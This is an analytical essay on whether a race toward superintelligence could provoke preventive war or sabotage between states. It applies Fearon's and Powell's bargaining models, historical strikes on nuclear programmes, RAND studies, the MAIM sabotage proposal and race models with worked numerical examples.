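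In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon tries to explain why governments sometimes miss such deals. One of his answers is that each side knows things about itself that it can't credibly share. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing its plans, and the Russians had no reason to believe it anyway.

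Better intelligence could in principle solve that problem. The other problem Fearon identifies is harder to solve, because it arises even when both sides know everything about each other.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

A state that is about to become much stronger would like to promise its neighbour that it won't exploit its new strength. But no authority above states can enforce such a promise. Once the balance of power has shifted, the stronger state can demand better terms and the neighbour will have to accept them. If the neighbour foresees this, it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*.

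In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, threatening to break up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have been glad to promise restraint to prevent a war, but both sides could see that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

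Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the First World War. Fearon thinks German leaders at first hoped Russia would back down, so the fear made them more willing to risk a war but didn't cause it alone. The political scientist Jack Levy, citing the historian Fritz Fischer, writes that German leaders wanted a war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. A state that attacks for preventive reasons often tries to make its enemy look like the aggressor, so its motive can be hard to identify afterwards.

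In Fearon's theory, there are two ways to avoid a preventive war. The rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours gain some too. Or the declining state can commit itself to fighting later instead of giving in to bigger demands. A nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack comes close to such a commitment. A state with such an arsenal can watch a rival grow much richer without fearing for its own survival, as long as it expects to keep that protection. If it expects AI to take the protection away, it has a strong motive to act.

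### A worked example

The logic fits into a two-period model in which whatever the states are disputing is worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1, but by the second period its chance of winning will have fallen to p2. The winner of a war now keeps everything in both periods, and the declining state loses c by fighting, so fighting now is worth 2p1 − c to it.

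To keep the peace, the rising state can hand over everything today, which is worth 1. For tomorrow it can credibly offer only p2, because by then the declining state will have only that much bargaining power (leaving aside the costs of a later war). The best peaceful deal is therefore worth 1 + p2, and the declining state attacks if

2p1 − c > 1 + p2

| Chance of winning now (p1) | Chance later (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Value of war | Best peace | Result |
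|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Attack |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Peace |

A smaller decline, a costlier war or a worse chance of winning now is each enough to restore peace.

Two periods make a short future, though, and a singleton could last for a very long time. With n periods, the declining state attacks if

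n × p1 − c > 1 + (n − 1) × p2

Suppose there are ten periods and c is 1, so that war still costs a tenth of everything at stake. If p2 is 0.1, the state attacks whenever its chance of winning now is above 29 percent, compared with 65 percent in the two-period version. A generous offer in the first period can't make up for nine bad periods afterward, so a state that expects a lasting loss has reason to attack even when it will probably lose. But if a war would cost more than about eight of the ten periods are worth, as a nuclear war might, attacking isn't worth it even if victory is certain.

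### What speed and lead do to the motive

Another political scientist, Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how much depends on the speed of the shift. What matters is how far power moves between one round of bargaining and the next. Fighting becomes rational when that movement is larger than the surplus from peace, which is whatever the fighting would have destroyed. If war destroys a fraction d of the stakes and both states care a lot about the future, the condition is roughly

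Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the change in the chance of winning from one round to the next. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, Δ has to be above 25 percentage points.

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is going to fall from 70 percent to 10 percent. If it falls by ten points a round for six rounds, the states can stay at peace by adjusting their deal each round, but if it falls by all 60 points in one round, the declining state attacks. A round is the time governments need to make a new deal, and faster AI research doesn't necessarily shorten it. If a deal takes a year, states could adjust to a takeoff that lasts six years, but a six-month takeoff might be over before they had renegotiated.

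A wide lead matters mainly because it lowers p1, the chance that an attack succeeds. An attack on an AI project succeeds if it stops the project or delays it long enough for the rival to catch up. An attack that delays the leader by six months wipes out a six-month lead but only a quarter of a two-year one. A leader that has already used its AI to improve its defences is also harder to attack.

A fast takeoff gives rivals more reason to attack, while a wide lead makes an attack less likely to work. But the motive for a preventive attack is greatest while the leader is still building its satellites and interceptors, because its rivals are strong then and expect to be weak later.

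Weapons that favour whoever strikes first make peace harder still. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each shoot the other in the back if they could. If a state wins 70 percent of the time when it attacks and 40 percent when it waits, no peaceful deal can hold unless the two sides' costs of war add up to at least 30 percent of the stake. Powell sees this as another case of shifting power, because a state that holds back gives its enemy the chance to strike first. A secret flaw in a command network could have this effect, since the attacker may lose the opportunity once the other side repairs it. Fearon doubts that such advantages often start wars by themselves, and expects them mostly to narrow the range of deals that both sides would accept.

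### When rivals have to guess

In the models so far, everyone knows how far power will shift and when. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) instead lets each state acquire a new weapon at an unpredictable time. In its central case, a monopolist has the weapon and a rival is trying to get it. The monopolist is now the declining state, because it will lose its advantage when the rival succeeds.

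Suppose the monopolist would win a war 90 percent of the time today but only 50 percent once its rival has the weapon. If they fight, each side loses a tenth of the stake that year and every year after. Both value next year's payoffs at 90 percent of this year's. Under Bas and Coe's condition, the monopolist attacks if its rival has more than about an 11 percent chance of getting the weapon within a year. A large expected shift in power therefore doesn't cause a war if it is unlikely to happen soon.

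If the rival's yearly chance of success rises as its research advances, the monopolist has a reason to wait. War would hurt the monopolist too, so it puts off attacking until the rival seems close. The rival may then succeed earlier than expected, which Bas and Coe think explains some cases in which a state seems to have let its rival catch up. Hiding its progress improves the rival's odds of succeeding before an attack, because the monopolist can't be sure when the rival is close.

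The same reasoning applies to rivals watching an AI leader. Rivals that plan to act only at the last moment have to recognise that moment when it comes. The government in the earlier example, which needed nine months to respond, could not act in time in a takeoff that goes from worrying to decisive in six. A faster takeoff therefore gives rivals more reason to attack but less time to do it, and governments that know this may decide to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

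Bas and Coe also found that war can break out before anyone has the weapon, and no one has superintelligence yet. War is more likely at this stage if states know what the technology will do and expect it to favour one side. If they know little about it, they'll probably assume that it will have a modest effect on the balance of power, because most new technologies do. Doubts about whether superintelligence is possible may therefore be making war less likely.

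In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a rising state that chooses whether to arm. If its rival would see the decision, the threat of a preventive war deters it, and peace holds. If it might be able to arm undetected, it may try, and its rival may then attack on ambiguous evidence, sometimes when the state has not been arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which found no active nuclear weapons programme.

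AI could make such mistakes common. In the earlier false-alarm example, a government that attacked on every alarm would hit about two ordinary projects for each dangerous one.

### Attacks that happened and attacks that did not

A.J.P. Taylor, in his history of European diplomacy from 1848 to 1918, wrote that every war between the great powers in that period "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Fearon quotes this with approval, though few historians would make so strong a claim. Cases in which a new weapon was about to spread resemble the AI case more closely.

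The clearest case of a monopolist attacking comes from New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began trading muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast. Fighting between tribes had been limited, but tribes with muskets then set out to destroy or enslave those without. They expected other tribes to get guns soon, and fighting at a distance let them attack with few losses. The Musket Wars lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, cut the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe see a preventive motive, which fits the timing, but old rivalries and opportunity could also explain much of the violence.

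The United States had a far more powerful monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it this way. Senior officials seriously considered attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and in June 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping "one on Stalin". Some historians stress the military dangers of such a war, since the United States had few bombs and had sent most of its army home, while Soviet forces could have overrun Western Europe. Others stress the immorality of killing millions of people without provocation.

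Bas and Coe add that American leaders thought they had time. Intelligence estimates gave 1953 as the most likely year for the first Soviet test, with a low probability of one in 1951 or 1952, but the test came in August 1949. The United States then carried out a large military build-up in just two years, so it could have prepared for war sooner if it had thought the danger was near. Bas and Coe accept that they can't tell from their model which explanation is right. All three could be true, but only the one about time would have stopped applying as the Soviet bomb came closer.

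China's nuclear programme twice came close to provoking an attack. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered striking its facilities before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few ways to deliver one. The Soviet Union did not attack, and it began border talks with China that October. Soviet leaders may only have wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

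Governments have attacked nuclear programmes that hadn't yet produced a weapon. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme over twelve days, and American bombers struck its deepest sites. Each attacker could expect to survive any retaliation. In the model's terms, the chance of success was high and the cost of war was low.

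Even so, the results were mixed. After Osirak, Iraq built a larger, secret programme that lasted until the Gulf War of 1991. After the 2025 strikes, international inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. A rival that bombs a data centre would face a worse version of this problem, because a developer can keep copies of its model weights anywhere. Bas and Coe note that a limited attack may harm the attacker less than a full war would, but the attacker may have to repeat it.

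In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted the times between 1941 and 2000 that states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered it. Both were more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged sharply, or if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. These findings suggest that hostility matters as well as the expected shift in power, which would help explain why the United States never considered bombing Britain or France as they built nuclear weapons.

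A state may also attack because it expects a preventive attack on itself. Some recent historians argue that Israel struck Egypt in June 1967 partly because it believed Egyptian troop movements were the start of an assault on its nuclear programme. Other historians reject this account. If the account is right, the state about to gain the weapon attacked first, and an AI leader that feared an attack on its data centres could do the same.

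The historical record therefore suggests that rivals seldom attack nuclear powers but do attack other states. Levy points out that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross an important threshold, and his clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons. AI has no equally clear threshold, so rivals may be slower to act and less sure when it is too late.

### How likely is an attack over AI?

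The most detailed study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from RAND, an American research organisation. It examines three scenarios in which the race for AGI could lead to a preventive attack. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

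A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables on which it bases them:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

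The first three correspond closely to the gap between p1 and p2, to p1 itself and to c. The fourth covers both armed conflict and extreme demands from a rival that has grown stronger. The fourth matters because a government that expects to fight eventually has less to lose by fighting now.

According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first. An attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, because states that are behind can then hope to catch up. The study also recommends building dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity to make attacks less effective and more expensive.

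Other writers at RAND also think AI probably won't cause the next big war. RAND's summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by Burdette, Mueller and colleagues, lists preventive war as one possible path to conflict, along with others such as accidents and bad advice from AI systems. They expect the forces that have restrained war in the past to keep working, including nuclear deterrence and leaders' habit of managing crises before they escalate. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that armies adapt to each other so quickly that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily. Leaders who believe this have little reason to attack over AGI.

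*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Experts disagree widely about the size of this risk. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Burdette's work at the low end of the range and that of Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at the high end.

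Much of the disagreement is about what leaders will come to believe. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. In the two-period example, suppose the rival's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.1 if all three claims are true and stays at 0.7 otherwise. With c at 0.2, the rival attacks only if it is more than 83 percent sure that all three are true. If the claims are independent, it has to be about 94 percent sure of each.

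Few governments would be that confident today. But the confidence required depends heavily on how long a future the model covers. In the ten-period version, with war still destroying a tenth of everything at stake, the rival attacks if it is more than 24 percent sure that all the beliefs are true, or about 62 percent sure of each. A government could become that confident after one alarming year. If the war might go nuclear, the expected losses rise and the rival must be more confident to attack. I think that risk is most of the case for RAND's low estimate.

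*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons for doubt. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. A government also seems unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and states might run a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. According to the paper, this is especially likely if the rival's best AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Policymakers would then lose their doubts about superintelligence just as they came to expect a large, fast shift in power.

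RAND exercises in which people played the American government support the idea that beliefs drive the response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The crisis was imaginary, so the exercises are better evidence of how people reason about AGI than of what a president would do.

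Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that explaining the power of advanced AI to governments helps them prepare but may also make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant is not a good solution, since a government that learns the truth late has less time to negotiate. Katzke and Futerman's three conditions for avoiding a serious risk of war are a close race, rivals' ignorance, and successful secrecy, though they think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale.

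RAND's finding about monopolies suggests that the leader may attack the follower, rather than the reverse, as is usually assumed. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and what it can do, so it is more certain of the coming loss than a follower could be. It may also have less to fear from retaliation and a better chance of winning today, which Bas and Coe call p10. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, attributes the peace of the Roman Empire to such a policy, with Rome attacking supposed threats until none remained.

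The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is the obvious counterexample, and it has some weight because the technology was so powerful. But the United States believed it had years left. An AI leader that is six months ahead can be nearly certain of losing its monopoly within a year unless it acts or pulls further ahead, while one that is two years ahead can afford to wait. A short lead therefore puts more pressure on the leader to attack, while a long one gives followers more reason to fear that they will never catch up.

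Followers can also foresee an attack by the leader. In Bas and Coe's model, a state that expects war once its rival has the new weapon has more reason to fight before then, because it gains less by keeping the peace. If governments come to believe that the first state with AGI will use force to remain the only one, some may try to stop the leader before it has AGI.

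## Sabotage as a threat against the leading project

A rival could try to stop the leading AI project without going to war, by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made this threat the core of *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They claim that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds.

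In their view, rivals would feel threatened however the bid turned out. If the leader lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. The leader's promises would not reassure rivals because of the commitment problem.

The threatened responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for escalating one step at a time. The leader gets a chance to back down at each step, and the attacker finds out whether a milder attack was enough.

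Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state acts first, to prevent a danger it sees coming, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear bomb. It adds that the saboteur can stay anonymous, since the leader may hold back simply because it expects someone to sabotage the project.

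MAIM is a prediction that states will sabotage a rival that gets too close to superintelligence. It is also a recommendation that states keep their own projects open to sabotage, for instance by not burying their data centres, so that both sides advance slowly and neither can pull far ahead. A state that believed the prediction but rejected the recommendation would start burying its data centres. If the recommendation worked, no single state could form a singleton by outpacing the others.

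### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney of IAPS split the prediction into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent likely).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If China does that, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

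Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them is valid even if the premises are related.

Delaney's numbers also imply that China attacks effectively in 42 percent of cases, and that in 17 percent it attacks and the United States presses on anyway, which is the outcome most likely to end in a major war. Delaney counts cyberattacks, which need not lead to war, so his figures don't necessarily contradict Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that preventive war over AI is unlikely.

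The best argument that China will expect to lose its power is that the feedback loop could turn a small lead into a military advantage. China's nuclear arsenal is the best counterargument, because even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch, so Chinese leaders might think they were safe.

Delaney expects China to act mainly because it would not trust the United States, which has a record of trying to change governments it dislikes, to respect its sovereignty. The American government could require its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor system without the same rule, but it may not want to accept such strict limits. The main reason for China to hold back is fear of escalation. Data centres also serve the civilian economy and the armed forces, so the United States might mistake a limited strike on them for a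 much larger attack.

Strikes on civilian AI projects are also far outside current norms, though perhaps less so than before. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But a war was already under way, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

The United States might back down because its public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return. But the United States might be able to continue its AI projects at protected or scattered sites. It might also think China was bluffing, since China took little action after many of its past "final warnings". Delaney answers that China could show it was serious by starting with small attacks, and that protecting the American projects would take time and money, which would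 help China catch up.

The premises also affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. If the United States expects China to attack and expects to back down in response, its best choice may be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. A threat meant to prevent a bid for dominance could therefore lead a country to make that bid in secret.

### Too fast, too slow and in between

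Delaney's argument depends heavily on takeoff speed. A takeoff that is too fast may be over before China can respond. If it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive strategic advantage, so there would be none for China to prevent. A takeoff of months to years probably leaves China the time and the motive to act. This suggests resistance is most likely at intermediate speeds, where Bostrom also expected turbulence.

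The table shows how such a peak can arise. The percentages are invented, and the last column multiplies the two before it.

| Length of takeoff | Chance that rivals can act in time | Chance that they then expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage | Chance of serious resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| Six months | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Two years | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Ten years | 98% | 10% | 10% |

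The peak moves towards the top of the table if governments decide quickly, because they can then contest faster takeoffs. It moves towards the bottom if the leader is years ahead, because a leader that far ahead could win a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff.

The critics disagree about how fast takeoff would be. MIRI warns that AI systems doing research on their own might advance too quickly for anyone to identify the danger and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years between fully automated research and superintelligence. The estimates by Davidson and Cotra also point to months, which gives the reply some support but puts takeoff close to the range where resistance is most likely.

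Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will come gradually, through many small steps, and arrive in some fields long before others. Discoveries will need checking and products will need factories, so he expects no single moment when anyone could gain total dominance. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. But he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that crossing one dramatic threshold could change them.

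The idea of a peak also assumes that rivals wait for the takeoff to start. If a government becomes convinced that a week-long takeoff is a year away, it has a year to act and knows that it will get no second chance. For that government, the fastest takeoff could be the one most worth attacking in advance. For this reason, MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states could choose earlier lines if automated research turned out to be too close to superintelligence.

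Even after a fast software takeoff, the leader might remain vulnerable for years if it had to build satellites and interceptors. But rivals can't count on having those years to attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues point out that a state that reaches superintelligence first may be able to block a later attack.

### Rivals that can catch up and rivals that can't

A rival has less reason to attack if it expects to stay close behind the leader. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney say China may well be in this position. When they wrote, they thought it was only about six months behind and could very likely steal an American model. If theft stays possible late into the takeoff, the leader may never get far enough ahead to give a rival reason to attack.

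In a comment under their essay, an apparent co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* agrees that a small and lasting gap in capability would weaken the motive for sabotage, but warns that accelerating growth could widen the gap. The commenter adds that stealing model weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. A rival that can steal the leader's model can therefore get much of what it wants without damaging anything.

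Theft may not be enough for a country with too few chips to run and improve the models it stole. Delaney raises this problem for China. It is much worse for Russia, which he thinks may have more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development.

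The leader has a different margin over each rival, so a close race between the United States and China wouldn't reassure Russia. If the threat of sabotage comes from nuclear powers that have no hope of catching up, a narrow lead over the runner-up does little to reduce it.

### Would the threat work?

Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear deterrence works because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming, tell who launched it and expect a devastating reply. The weapons don't launch themselves, and all sides understand how deterrence works. They think each of these conditions is missing or doubtful for AI sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on acting first and doesn't require a force that survives an attack or a known attacker. This answers the objections about retaliation, but a state that acts first still has to know when to act.

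**Red lines.** A leader can add a little more computing power or automation each month and never take a step big enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at a huge fleet of AI systems that design the next generation entirely on their own. That line would be hard to apply. In Anthropic's figures for 2026, Claude came to lead a much larger share of the company's research within six months, but AI did none of the measured work entirely alone, so on a strict reading Anthropic had not crossed the line.

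They answer that a line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian pilots, who don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. These examples are weaker than they look, because both sides can see a blackout or a jet crossing a border, but nobody outside a laboratory can see its researchers handing over more of their work.

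**Visibility.** Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten other targets until the leader let inspectors in, but governments tend to resist that kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but it is a bigger problem for MAIM than for strategies that don't depend on seeing the danger in time.

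**Protected and scattered computing.** *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early RAND critique. Its main point, as Mazarr restates it, is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI adds that developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, so sabotage is more likely to delay a project than end it. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

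Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are easier to attack than this suggests. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they produce so much heat, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years. A leader that protected itself against all these threats would have less time and money for research.

Even reliable sabotage may not deter. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well try. Suppose winning the race is worth V, sabotage stops a racing project with probability s, and the attacks then do extra harm E beyond the loss of the project. If giving up is worth nothing, the state gives up only when

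E > V × (1 − s) / s

The extra harm has to exceed a ninth of the value of winning if sabotage works 90 percent of the time, the whole value if it works half the time, and three times the value if it works a quarter of the time. MIRI also concludes that the less dependable the sabotage is, the more its users must threaten wider punishment. If both sides agreed to slow down, giving up would be worth something, so a milder threat could be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead towards such agreements.

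An agreement would also have to last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, notes that a state with AI able to automate research might be able to restart development quickly even with few chips. States might have to delete such systems, and proving that they had would be difficult.

A state threatened with sabotage can escalate by making threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. As with espionage, better security could make things worse, because it could leave rivals with only missiles to threaten with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call that situation dangerously unstable. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

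Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race, and argue that agreed escalation ladders and regular talks would reduce them. That is plausible for small cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other. Their comparison with Iran doesn't support the argument for higher steps on the ladder, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Two proposals from RAND would make AI projects harder to attack instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to disperse and protect their systems so that an attack would achieve little. He argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could win by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes routine. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also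 relies on resilience.

Whether to protect AI projects from sabotage or leave them vulnerable depends largely on takeoff speed. If AI advances gradually, rivals can live with projects they can't stop. If one project is about to leap ahead, protecting it from sabotage removes its rivals' last mild option, and they will want to act before the protection is finished.

### Games and exercises

In game theory, whether states sabotage each other depends on how much a state gains by getting ahead alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but each government does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, and so does adding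 repeated rounds, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that both sides share, such as misuse and loss of control.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Suppose a state gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If racing alone is worth 5, racing is always better, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke a war, the state holds back when it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Shared risks therefore help only if governments believe in them and can check on each other.

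*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of disaster might not be enough to restrain states. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, a first strike that succeeds with probability π is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than D × (1 − π) / π, where D is the damage if the strike fails. At a 10 percent chance of success, the prize has to be more than nine times the damage. In the paper's model of the AI race, waiting doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, so even an enormous D doesn't make states more careful. If a state had a reliable way to stop its rival's project, D would matter again, because waiting would then be safer than racing.

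Abecassis has also watched people play out the contest in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese teams often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the players' assumptions about sabotage shaped the results.

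If the exercises are right, sabotage changes the gap in capability only when it slows one project more than the other. If sabotage halves the leader's speed, an undisturbed follower that starts eight months behind draws level after 16 months. If it halves both speeds, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower needs 16 months to reach the leader's present level, so the lead doubles in calendar time. To catch up, a follower that started two years behind would have to keep the leader at half speed for four years without suffering any sabotage in return.

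## What the leader does with its margin

How hard rivals resist also depends on what the leader does with its lead. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a website about law and national security, that American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. He sorted the American government's options by how much they would slow AI development. The government can race at full speed. It can give up a few of the six months for safety and still finish first. It can slow down for longer if it also slows China, through stricter export controls, hacking or even missile strikes. Or it can make a deal with China, so it no longer needs the lead as a buffer.

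### Speed

Racing can shorten the time a leader spends building its satellites and interceptors. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also makes a political case for keeping the lead, calling it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power among nations.

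A leader can stay ahead without going as fast as possible, though. Export controls lengthen its lead by slowing the follower, and they don't make the takeoff any faster.

Racing also makes peace harder to keep. In the earlier bargaining example, the two states could stay at peace when the rival's chance of winning a war fell by 10 percentage points a round. If the leader goes three times as fast, that chance falls by 30 points a round, which is above Powell's 25-point threshold for fighting.

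Kokotajlo puts losing control of the AI first on his list of dangers, ahead of concentrated power and a third world war. A leader that shares this worry will want to use some of its lead to work on safety.

### Safety

How much safety a leader can afford depends on how close its rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The model has four main ingredients:

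- *Capability* is a team's skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than taking risks.
- *Safety* is a number that each team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI works as intended if the team wins. If the AI doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster.
- *Enmity*, or e, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
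- *Information* is what the teams know about their own and each other's capability.

In the model, precautions slow a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose everyone's capability is public, enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2. That would give it almost a 20 percent chance of success, which is better than the nothing it gets by losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions at all. In general,

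leader's safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The leader wins in both cases, so a close rival changes only how dangerous the winning AI is.

The table uses the paper's formulas to give the average chance of disaster when µ is 1.

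| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the top two are usually closer together. The average gap between them is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. This doesn't hold when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

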